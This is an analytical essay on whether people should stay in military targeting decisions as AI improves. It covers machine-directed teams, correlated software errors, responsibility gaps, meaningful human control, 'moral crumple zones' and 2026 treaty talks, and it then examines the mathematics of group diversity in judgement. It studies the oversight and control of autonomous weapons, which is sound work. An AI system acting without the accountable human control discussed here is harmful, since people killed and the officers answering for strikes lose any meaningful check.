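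On some tasks, a human reviewer may be worth keeping even if the team scores below the machine alone. Suppose a system produces 100 plans, 97 of them viable, and a reviewer catches two of the three bad plans but also rejects 5% of the good ones, or about five. By a simple count of correct decisions, the reviewer makes the system worse. But when the software can produce another good plan in seconds, losing five does little harm, while a single bad plan could get a crew killed.

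### Machine heads and human hands

If software plans better than people do, people may end up carrying out its plans. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, predict this for much of land and naval warfare. They call such teams minotaurs, after the creature with a bull's head on a man's body, because the machine directs the people. The defence analyst Paul Scharre had earlier described future military teams as centaurs, in which people direct the machines.

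Their reason is that software has become good at the mental work of war faster than robots have become good at the physical work. A program can combine data from drones, satellites and cameras to pick out enemy vehicles, but hauling a gun through mud, clearing a building or servicing a ship's engine still takes people. Drones make robots look more capable than they are, because flying machines do not have to deal with rubble or handle objects. Amazon's warehouses already work the way Sparrow and Henschke describe. Algorithms decide where each product goes, and workers could not find the goods without a device that tells them where to walk. In the military version, a crew would load a gun and fire it at targets that a program had chosen.

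An army can arrive at this arrangement without choosing it. Soldiers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. They may also have good reason to follow the advice, because the software draws on more sensors than any soldier can. Once the software is reliable enough, a soldier who overrules it puts comrades at risk, so soldiers gradually come to treat its advice as an order.

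Sparrow and Henschke think the moral case for teams led by machines is strong. Machine direction could reduce deaths from friendly fire, expose soldiers to less danger and help the side with a just cause to win. But under machine direction, machines also send people to their deaths. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, and it is hard to see how a machine could show the respect this requires. Republican political philosophy provides another objection, since it holds that people are unfree when they live under arbitrary power. A machine's power over soldiers seems arbitrary because a machine cannot give or answer reasons.

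The reply to both objections is that human generals also sacrifice soldiers' lives for larger purposes, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. Sparrow and Henschke concede that this makes command by machines look much like command in general. They still sense something wrong with command by machines, because it seems to express the idea that machines matter more than people. They add that anyone who thinks machines should not be allowed to give people orders will find it hard to explain why machines should be allowed to kill people.

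Their prediction also complicates the second view's proposed division of labour. Political leaders and senior officers would set the goals, but most people in the force would receive their goals from software.

### The same mistake everywhere

Consistency makes machines attractive on grounds of fairness, but it also spreads their mistakes. Suppose 20 crews each choose a weapon every day, and each crew gets it wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, two crews fail on an average day, and it is practically impossible for all 20 to fail on the same day. If all 20 instead follow one program that is wrong on 10% of days, the average is still two failures a day, but all 20 crews fail together one day in ten. An army can cope with two failures a day much more easily than with a day when all 20 crews fail. Software that doesn't account for cloud, as in Claude's example, could make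 the same bad recommendation to every crew under the same overcast sky.

Supporters of machine leadership can answer that a shared mistake is easier to correct. In DASH-2, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of its recommendations that were valid from 70% to more than 90%. One fault therefore caused more than two-thirds of its invalid recommendations, and a repair could reach every crew at once, faster than any training course improves human judgement.

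This answer works when developers find the fault first, as they did in Las Vegas, where crews were on hand to criticise the software. An enemy who finds it first can wait for a cloudy day to attack. Some faults would not show up as failures. If a program's limit on civilian deaths is too high, its strikes will still hit their targets, including those a more cautious officer would have refused to strike.

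## The case that people must stay because someone has to answer for the decision

Scharre (2017), in *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, asked diplomats which decisions in war they would still want people to make, and why, if they had every technology they could imagine. Supporters of the third view answer that people should still decide whether to kill, even if the second view is right about performance and software one day chooses targets better than any officer, because somebody has to answer for the decision and a machine cannot.

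### Three roles in one cockpit

On 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, two American F-15E fighters set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched a weapon with an infrared sensor in its nose, which a crew member used to steer it remotely. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later showed the clear outline of a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing identifiable as a radar.

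In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Scharre uses this incident to distinguish three human roles. The officer was an *essential operator*, because the weapon was accurate only if someone steered it. The crew were *moral agents*, who judged that the target was not worth the damage to a church. They were also a *failsafe*, able to stop the attack when the facts differed from what they had expected.

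Automation can replace people as operators while keeping them as moral agents and a failsafe. A satellite-guided bomb needs nobody to steer it, but a crew can still fill the other two roles if they can watch the target and abort the strike while the bomb is in flight. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over bases, tracks incoming rounds by itself and avoids firing on friendly aircraft more reliably than a person could. An operator still confirms each target before the system fires. This pause stops one mistake from leading to many, much as a circuit breaker halts trading in a financial market.

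As machines improve, people are needed less as essential operators, and as failsafes they have fewer errors to catch. The CNAS report predicts that the failsafe role will last longer because people respond flexibly to events nobody planned for. The moral agent's role is unaffected because it never depended on the machine's accuracy. A sharper camera would have shown the crew the church sooner, but someone would still have had to decide whether attacking a radar parked beside it was worth the risk to the church. Programmers can write a rule for such cases, but then they, or the commander who approved the rule, have made the moral judgement in advance.

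Keeping a person in the decision may lead to more strikes on the wrong target. Suppose software alone would hit the wrong target in 10 of every 1,000 strikes, and software with a human approver would do so in 15, because the approver sometimes overrules it wrongly. Anyone who insists on the approver accepts five more of these mistakes so that a person can answer for all 15. That needs a strong justification, and the one philosophers have discussed most is the responsibility gap.

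### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, wrote about learning machines in general. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the paper on minotaurs, applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer robots* (2007). Together their argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise.
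2. A machine that learns while in use acts on rules that its makers did not write and its users cannot predict.
3. So neither its makers nor its users have enough control over some of its actions.
4. The machine cannot be morally responsible either.
5. A just way of fighting requires that someone can answer for the deaths it causes.
6. So it is wrong to fight with weapons of this kind.

The first three steps come from Matthias. Normally, the user answers for the results if a machine behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for them if it doesn't. This arrangement breaks down when the machine learns. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records how hard each kind of ground was to cross and uses those records to steer. If it drives into a hole, no operator will have given the command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and the decision came from data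 the rover gathered on Mars. Society already accepts some accidents as nobody's fault and shares the cost, but Matthias expects learning machines to cause more and more such accidents.

He also considers having an expert check each decision. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. He points out that if every such machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. The same is true of a drone built to keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio link.

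Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that, without malfunctioning, bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear whom to try when the aircraft made the decision. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets. Blaming them for what a machine designed to choose for itself does is also like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

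The commander is a better candidate to hold responsible, since an officer who fires long-range artillery answers for shells that land off target. But Sparrow thinks this comparison fails as machines become more autonomous, because the officer would be answering for a choice the machine made. Putting the machine on trial makes little sense unless punishment could make it suffer in a way that people would find morally compelling. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a person, so sending it to war would still put a person at risk.

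Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control fully but too immature to blame. An army can declare the commander responsible, but Sparrow concludes that this is unfair to the commander and that blaming nobody is unfair to the people killed.

### Where critics attack the argument

One reply to step 3 is that a commander still controls whether to launch a weapon, even if they may not control what it does afterward, and that releasing something unpredictable near civilians is itself a blameworthy choice. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, holds that the law of war already requires commanders to know enough about how a weapon works to be responsible for using it. On this account, commanders who do not understand a weapon should not use it, so their ignorance does not excuse them.

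Commanders also answer for people they cannot fully control. A Marine company commander, for example, may be legally accountable for what individual Marines do once deployed (Alexander, 2025, *Conscientious Centaurs*). But a Marine who commits a crime can also stand trial, so the commander is not the only person who can be held responsible.

A recent attack suggests that this reply works for today's weapons. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that on 6 July 2026 Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with drones that flew entirely outside their operators' control. Their software was trained to find fuel canisters. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing all of them. The youngest, Tetiana Bubynets, was 19. Moffett describes this as the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, and thinks treating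 all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime.

But people chose that kind of target, trained the software to find it and launched the drones at a city. The drone that went astray is more like Sparrow's example of a stray shell than his example of an aircraft that decides to kill prisoners. The main obstacle to a trial is that the people responsible are on the other side of a war.

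Step 4 has critics too. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the claim that no person or machine would be an appropriate target for punishment. But even if punishing a robot made sense, it might not satisfy the victims' relatives, who Sparrow thinks are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

Others reject step 5. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't always a problem. Danaher (2022) goes further and calls some gaps virtuous. He argues that delegating tragic choices to machines can reduce the burden on the people who would otherwise make them, but only if people accept that nobody will be responsible in the usual way.

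In war, part of this burden is moral injury, the damage to people's conscience from doing, or failing to prevent, something they believe is wrong. Scharre, whom Alexander quotes, accepts that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer from it if machines did the killing, but asks what sort of people we would be if we gave machines that burden. Alexander doubts that soldiers would be spared, because people can become attached to the machines they fight alongside and may feel guilty about what the machines do. If he is right, an army that accepted the gap could lose accountability while its soldiers still felt guilty.

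*The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the idea behind most of these objections, that a weapon is unacceptable because it is not human. Heller disputes, for example, the claim that machines can never comply with the law of war because they lack compassion. In the earlier example, someone persuaded by Heller would probably choose the 10 wrongful strikes over the 15. Conroy adds that people in the loop arguably planned some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in current conflicts, and that the AI did exactly as they asked. So having someone to blame does not by itself protect civilians.

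### Two conditions for meaningful human control

If responsibility depends on control, the third view needs an account of control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) points out that people may have to supervise systems that work far faster and on a far larger scale than they can follow, so a person's presence is not enough. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapted ideas from the free will debate to propose two conditions for control. *Many roads lead to Rome*, a study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, quotes both conditions.

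*Tracking* means that the system demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. If a school bus stops beside the truck that may carry a missile launcher, the presence of children should change what the system does. *Tracing* means that at least one person who designed or uses the system has a proper moral understanding of its actions.

These conditions do not necessarily require anyone to approve each shot. Aegis in an automatic mode might meet them if its packages of behaviour respond to the right things and the captain understands them. An officer who approves every strike may still lack control if the software leaves the school bus off the screen and nobody involved knows it can do that.

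Tracking also raises the question of whose reasons the system should follow. Statman and colleagues found that officers and academics disagree about proportionality, so whoever makes that choice for the program should be able to defend it.

### The person who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that an organisation may keep a person in an automated system mainly to absorb blame, a position she calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but in an automated system the nearest person protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame.

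The National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation* applies the idea to a person supervising a self-driving car on a boring road. The car drives, but the person is responsible if it crashes. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, the backup driver had to answer for the death, but Uber and the state, which had allowed the tests, did not.

In a military version, an officer has a few seconds to approve a target that software has found, ranked and checked. If the strike kills a family, the officer can be made to answer for the deaths because their name is on the approval, and the army and the manufacturer then have less reason to fix the system. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The AI operators in Feldman and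 colleagues' design could be in a similar position, since they would answer for models that other people had trained.

Elish's warning means that blame should fall on whoever had control, though it doesn't refute the third view. If an officer had no time to look at the evidence, the people who set that pace should answer for the result. Sparrow raised a related problem in 2007 with the example of a pilot whose display uses AI to label aircraft as friend or foe. If a label is wrong, it is hard to blame the pilot for trusting it, even though the pilot made the final decision.

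### What the rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* quotes the January 2023 version, which requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise this judgment beforehand, by deciding where and when to activate the weapon, so the directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Alexander reads the directive as keeping people in or on the loop, which is stricter than the quoted wording.

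It is difficult to decide what counts as appropriate judgement. In January, Deveraux (2026) urged the Department of War to define it for the whole engagement instead of focusing on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls on Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. Its argument is practical: autonomy is most useful when decisions must be fast or communications are cut, but AI models are also most fragile and automation bias is strongest in those conditions.

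The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty with stricter limits. The treaty would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where. Better software might make a weapon more predictable, but the ban on targeting people would apply however accurate the weapon was.

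Governments considered such a treaty in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Campaign groups had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). On 21 November the conference instead gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

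The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. More than 100 states favoured a treaty, but Russia dragged out the talks and the United States opposed binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed out that, the month before, 163 states had backed a UN committee resolution calling for negotiations.

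For now, the general law of war has to cover these weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that it cannot, because it governs human decisions. He describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, about two years earlier. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". This seems to count against the argument, because a commander who launches a swarm knowing it will kill everything in the area has made a decision that existing law can cover.

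### A platoon leader in Khowst

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgement using a case in which his own failed. In August 2009 his US Army Ranger platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

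He accepts that software might have changed the outcome by comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he does not want it to make the decision. One reason is that he believes soldiers in close combat understand things computers can't. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks telling these apart takes human judgement. His own story is weak evidence for this, since several highly trained people misread the scene, and better machines could weaken his argument further.

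The story is much better evidence about responsibility. The commander knew at once whose decision it was, and the wounded men had someone to ask for an explanation. More accurate software would not have provided that. The incident is weak evidence for the first view because the snipers, the gunners and the intercepts all agreed, so Ramos had no dissenter to listen to.

### Whether consciences have to differ

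A person who answers for a strike must be able to refuse it, and no commander can fully predict when someone will refuse on grounds of conscience. It is less clear whether an army that wants people who can refuse should also want them to differ in when they would refuse.

One argument for keeping people in the decision is that rules can't cover every case. In *Army of None*, Scharre recalls a young girl who was spotting for the enemy near his team's position. The laws of war set no minimum age for combatants, so she was a lawful target, but the team withdrew without shooting her. A program that attacked every lawful target would have fired. *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*, from Stanford News, reports that Scharre asked how anyone would begin to write such rules in advance. If people could list every refusal beforehand, software could follow the list. Conscience matters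 most in cases that nobody has listed, and people are likely to differ in those cases.

Reed describes another refusal in *Keep the Human in the Loop*. As a volunteer soldier in Ukraine in 2022, he asked to drop a grenade from a drone on a Russian observation post because he wanted his first confirmed kill. His platoon commander said no, since the Russians would take revenge and nobody needed to die. Reed has never been sure a machine would have made the same decision. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that systematic, dispassionate killing may lead to more violence, in which case consistency is itself a danger.

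The opposing view is that the law requires every officer to meet the same standard, and that a conscience that varies can also fail. Reed writes that restraint and its collapse are both human. He once held his fire through a 20-minute firefight in Iraq because there were women and children in front of his gun, but he also recounts a former soldier's report that men in a later unit of his shot bound prisoners.

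The second answer is more convincing on responsibility itself. Responsibility requires each officer to be able to respond to moral reasons, but it does not require officers to respond differently from one another. If ten officers would all refuse the same unlawful strike, each is fully responsible, and civilians are safer than if only five would refuse.

But the law mostly limits what officers may do and often leaves them free to do less. An army can therefore hold everyone to the same upper limit and let officers follow their own consciences below it. If an order allows up to five civilian deaths for a target, no officer may accept six, but one might refuse to strike if three were expected. The refusals that Scharre and Reed describe were of this kind. Such refusals can still lead to deaths, for instance if a missile launcher survives and fires the next day.

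A refusal also protects nobody if the commander then finds another officer who agrees to the strike. Suppose each officer has a 30% chance of refusing a doubtful strike, independently of the others. If the first refusal is final, the strike goes ahead 70% of the time. If the commander can ask up to three officers, it goes ahead 97.3% of the time. An army that wants its officers' consciences to affect which strikes happen must therefore let one refusal stop a strike, even though the officer who refuses will sometimes be wrong.

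## When variety helps a group and when it only adds error

The first two views disagree about whether differences between people improve or spoil a force's decisions. Much of this is a matter of arithmetic, because the same differences can do either, depending on how the force turns several people's judgements into one decision.

### Three estimates of one number

Suppose three analysts estimate how many fighters are in a village. The true number is 100, and they say 80, 100 and 150. Their average is 110, so the group is wrong by 10. Statisticians usually square errors, which makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The group's squared error is 100. The analysts' own squared errors are 400, 0 and 2,500, which average 967. The difference of 867 equals the spread of the estimates, meaning the average squared distance between each estimate and 110.

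The same relation holds for any set of estimates:

*squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − spread of the estimates*

To see why, split each analyst's error into two parts: the distance from their estimate to the group's average, and the distance from that average to the truth. Squaring the error gives the square of each part plus twice the product of the parts. These products cancel when added across the group, because distances above and below an average sum to zero. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) credits the result to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). The social scientist Scott Page calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem and uses it to argue that groups reason better when their members differ.

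Since the spread can't be negative, the average is never worse than picking one analyst at random, but it can easily be worse than the best analyst, who was exactly right in this example. A commander who knew in advance who that would be should have ignored the other two.

*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that a group with more spread is sure to be more accurate only when compared with a group that has the same average individual error, and that adding diversity often raises that average. If the third analyst had said 180 instead of 150, the spread would have more than doubled, to 1,867, but the group's squared error would have risen from 100 to 400. If the third analyst had still said 150 but the first had said 50, the spread would have risen to 1,667 and the group's error would have fallen to zero, because the first analyst's underestimate would have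 cancelled the third's overestimate.

The identity holds only for squared errors and a plain average. Wood and colleagues complain that people often wrongly cite it to explain why every combination of models works. Approving a strike is a yes-or-no decision, and disagreement can do harm in such decisions. Suppose five analysts vote on whether the truck carries a launcher and split three to two. Researchers call the disagreement "good" diversity if the majority is right and "bad" diversity if the majority is wrong.

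### Judges who miss together

How much an average gains from extra judges depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Let s² be the variance of one judge's errors, which measures how widely they scatter. Let r be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always miss in the same direction by the same amount. For *n* judges who are equally good, the variance of the average is

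s²[r + (1 − r)/*n*]

The formula adds two things. Each judge's own scatter contributes s²/*n*, which shrinks as the group grows. The errors that pairs of judges share contribute rs²(1 − 1/*n*), which does not. The table gives the result as a multiple of s²:

| Number of judges | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
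| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

The average of three judges with a correlation of 0.2 therefore has a lower variance (0.47s²) than the average of ten with a correlation of 0.6 (0.64s²). Even two judges with a correlation of 0.2 reach 0.60s², which judges with a correlation of 0.6 can approach but never reach, however many are averaged. A statistics lecture from Carnegie Mellon University makes the general point that unless the correlation is zero, the variance levels off above zero however many terms are averaged.

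This limit applies to random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees, each a program that classifies a case through a series of questions. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (O'Connell, 2026) shows that part of a forest's variance comes from dependence between the trees and would remain even with infinitely many of them. Designers reduce this dependence by randomly restricting the questions available to each tree. When Wood and colleagues combined 20 trees to read handwritten digits, the combination cut the error by about 14.5% with this restriction and about 9% without it, a difference they attribute entirely to the extra diversity.

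Making people's errors differ is harder. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu modelled what makes two judges agree, including how reliable they are and how much weight each gives to different cues. The most important factor was how closely the cues agreed with one another. If a decoy looks like a launcher on the camera, the infrared sensor and the radar, a former artillery observer and a radar technician will probably both be fooled, even if they look at different screens. A force that wants independent judgements may therefore gain more from adding a sensor that fails in a different way than from adding a person with a different background. The force also has to measure the correlation between two models, or between a model and a person.

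The formula covers only scatter. If all ten judges overestimate by 20, so does their average. When judges lean in different directions, their biases can partly cancel. Wood and colleagues show that mixing sufficiently different types of model reduces bias this way, while combining copies of one type trained on different data leaves it unchanged.

### One officer for each case

Military staffs often don't average anything. One officer is on watch, or one operator supervises a group of drones, and that person's judgement stands. Bias is then the average error over many judgements, noise is how far the judgements scatter around their own average, and

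*mean squared error = bias² + noise²*

If the commander instead sends each report to whichever of the same three analysts is on shift, their estimates would average 110 over many reports, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. Adding the squared noise of 867 gives a mean squared error of 967, almost ten times what it was when the commander averaged their answers. This is the earlier identity with one term moved to the other side. Averaging subtracts the spread from the individuals' error, but all of it remains when each case goes to one person.

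This reconciles much of the dispute between the first two views. The second view is right about an officer who decides alone, because variety between shifts adds error by making the outcome depend on who is on duty. If a staff pools its judgements and the errors differ enough, the first view is right. Whatever the value of his unusual background, Petrov was in the position of the lone officer, since nobody was averaging his opinion with his colleagues'.

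The two arrangements also call for different remedies. Suppose common training leads all three analysts to estimate 110. When one analyst handles each case, the squared error falls from 967 to 100. When the commander averages their estimates, it is 100 with or without the training. But if the training leads all three to estimate 150, the squared error is 2,500 under both arrangements, and a second opinion from another of the analysts won't reveal it. Replacing the analysts with one program also makes the estimates consistent, but it carries the same risk of an error that a second opinion from the same source won't reveal.

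Pooling people's judgments takes time. Staff at an air base planning the next day's strikes have that time, but a ship's crew under missile attack may not. Pooling also works only on questions that have a right answer, so it can improve an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill but cannot settle how many deaths would be acceptable.

### Bees that start fanning at different temperatures

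Averaging treats each case as a separate problem, but the first view is partly about a force that keeps adjusting as its surroundings change. There is good evidence from honeybees that variety can help a group make such adjustments.

Honeybees must keep their brood at about 35°C. They fan their wings when the nest is too warm and huddle and shiver when it is too cold, with no bee in charge. A queen normally mates with many males, so her workers have different fathers. *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (Julia Jones and colleagues, 2004) compared such colonies with colonies whose workers all had one father. *Genetische diversiteit belangrijk voor stabiele temperatuur van broednest* (Vennaas, 2005), a Dutch account of the work, reports that the researchers used four colonies of each kind, matched for number of workers and amount of brood, and recorded nest temperatures for four weeks. Both groups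 averaged 35°C, but the varied colonies stayed between 34.6 and 35.4°C, while the uniform ones ranged three times as widely, from 33.8 to 36.2°C. When the researchers heated the surrounding room to 40°C for an hour, temperatures in the uniform colonies fluctuated almost four times as much as in the varied ones.

The explanation is that bees with different fathers start fanning at different temperatures. If 1,000 bees all started at exactly 36°C, none would fan just below that temperature and all would fan just above it, so the nest would cool too far, they would all stop, and it would heat up again. If their thresholds were spread evenly from 35 to 37°C, about 500 bees would fan at 36°C, and the number would rise and fall with the heat. In a third experiment, the researchers warmed two colonies, each with five fathers, from 25 to 40°C and used DNA to identify the fathers of the bees fanning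 at the entrance. In one colony, the offspring of two fathers hardly fanned, and those of two others did much of the fanning.

Eight colonies is a small sample, and fanning is only part of what keeps a nest stable. *Limits and mechanisms of honey bee colonial thermoregulation in the heat* reports a later experiment in which heat stored passively in honey, wax and the bees' bodies buffered a heated colony far more than anything the bees did. The earlier result still illustrates the difference between average accuracy and robustness, because the two kinds of colony had the same average temperature and differed only in how much it fluctuated.

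A drone force might benefit in a similar way. If all its operators switch models at the same warning sign, an enemy who can fake the sign can make the whole force switch at once. Operators with different thresholds would switch a few at a time, which would also leave time to see whether switching helped.

The bee analogy fails for decisions to fire. A bee that starts fanning early moves a little air, and the colony's response is the sum of thousands of small, reversible actions. If any one of 20 officers can launch a missile, the force launches as soon as the most easily alarmed officer does. The more their thresholds vary, the sooner that is likely to happen.

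### Bots that make mistakes on purpose

Even random behaviour can help a group, in the right amount. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people online to play a colouring game in 230 networks of 20 positions each. Every player chose one of three colours and could see only the colours of the players they were linked to. The group won if it reached a state within five minutes where no two linked players had the same colour, and everyone earned more the sooner it finished.

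Players in this game get stuck when each has chosen the best colour available given their neighbours' choices, but a clash remains that no single change can fix. Someone then has to make a move that looks wrong given their neighbours' colours. In most sessions, the researchers replaced three of the players with bots, simple programs that chose whichever colour reduced clashes with their neighbours, though some picked at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots sat in the best-connected, least connected or random positions.

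People alone solved 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Groups whose bots had 10% noise and held the best-connected positions solved 17 of 20, with a median of 103.1 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of noise and position was significantly better than people alone. In the central positions, bots with no noise reduced the number of clashes, but the remaining ones lasted longer. Bots with 30% noise shortened clashes but created more of them. With 10% noise, clashes were both fewer and shorter, even between people who had no link to a bot.

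With nine comparisons, one may succeed by luck. The successful one had a p-value of 0.015, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear 1.5% of the time if the bots had no effect. Nine independent tries would produce at least one such result about one time in eight. Luck is less likely here because a test of all the conditions together also showed a difference, and a further experiment with 340 people, who knew they were playing with bots, produced similar solution times. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (2021) later extended the idea to groups made up entirely of software. The economist Simon Gächter suggested in a commentary that researchers could use the approach to work out how much noise to add to other networks and where.

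This experiment is the best evidence that moment-to-moment variation within one agent, which is usually noise, can be useful. But the useful noise came from machines, which can control the amount precisely, unlike a tired analyst. A wrong colour also delayed the players by only a second or two. An army could sensibly add some randomness to software that searches for routes or plans, where someone checks the result before anyone acts on it, but not to the decision to strike.

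### Does diversity beat ability?

Getting stuck is also central to the best-known mathematical argument for varied teams. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated problem solvers on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100 for solution quality. A solver had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the points at those distances ahead and moved whenever it found a higher value, until none of its steps led to an improvement. Each solver started where the last had stopped, and the group finished when all of them were stuck at the same point.

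With step lengths from 1 to 12, there are 1,320 possible solvers. Hong and Page compared the ten that did best alone with ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the best ten averaged 92.56 as a group and the random ten averaged 94.53. The best solvers used similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. All the solvers were competent, scoring between 84.3 and 87.3 alone in one typical run.

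Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain this. It assumes that no solver makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that some solver can improve on any solution except the best, and that one solver is better than all the rest. Under these assumptions, for some group size, a group drawn at random will beat a group of the best performers selected from a larger random draw. Hong and Page summed up their results as "diversity trumps ability".

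The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. In her counterexample, two solutions are equally good, and some solvers switch back and forth between them without improving. Ruling out ties fixes this, but the corrected theorem still tells us little about people. Suppose there are six solvers, and each throw of a die picks one. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick all six, who by assumption always find the best solution together. Ten thousand throws will pick the best solver well over fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that one solver, which sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares a group that includes every solver with fifty copies of one, which is not a choice an army faces when it picks its staff.

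Thompson also thought the simulation demonstrated the value of randomness, not diversity. She built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the typical random group. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, found that the measure is flawed because it compares step lengths position by position. It counts a solver with steps 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from one with steps 9, 5 and 6. When Grim and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible, these clearly beat the random groups, so coverage explains the simulation better than randomness does. A companion paper, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), defends the same conclusion.

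Some critics do not accept even a repaired version of the Hong-Page theorem. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that its conclusion follows trivially from its premises and offers an opposing "Ability Trumps Diversity" theorem. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* finds Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but calls her point about randomness valuable. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

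Grim and colleagues did the most useful work on that last question. They repeated the simulation with groups of nine, and the randomly chosen group beat the group of best performers in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But on a ring of random values, the best solvers on one problem are no better than others on the next, so their success is mostly luck. Grim and colleagues then made the rings smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values and skill on one problem carried over to another. Once the rings were smooth enough, the best performers won by a small margin. The random groups regained their lead when solvers could choose from a wider range of step lengths. Smaller groups favoured the best performers.

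The right team for an army therefore depends on how well past success predicts future success. Planning a supply route through familiar terrain is a smooth problem, and the best planners should do it. A new kind of enemy jamming may be closer to a random problem, which favors a mixed group that tries many approaches. Grim and colleagues note that a brief to the US Supreme Court relied on the result to support diversity in the armed forces. That stretches the result, because the simulation concerns different search methods, and whether people of different backgrounds use different methods is a separate, empirical question.

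In the model, every solver can also see at once whether a new solution is better than the old one, so a bad idea never does harm. Judging new ideas is much harder in war. Page explains in *Making the Difference* that variety helps problem solving because people combine their tools, not because their errors average out. An officer's trick for spotting hidden vehicles can spread through the force in this way, as Feldman and colleagues hope, but only if the others can tell that it works.

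### What the group needs

Variety improves a group's decisions when its members make different errors, each member is good enough, and the group can combine their judgements or choose among them.

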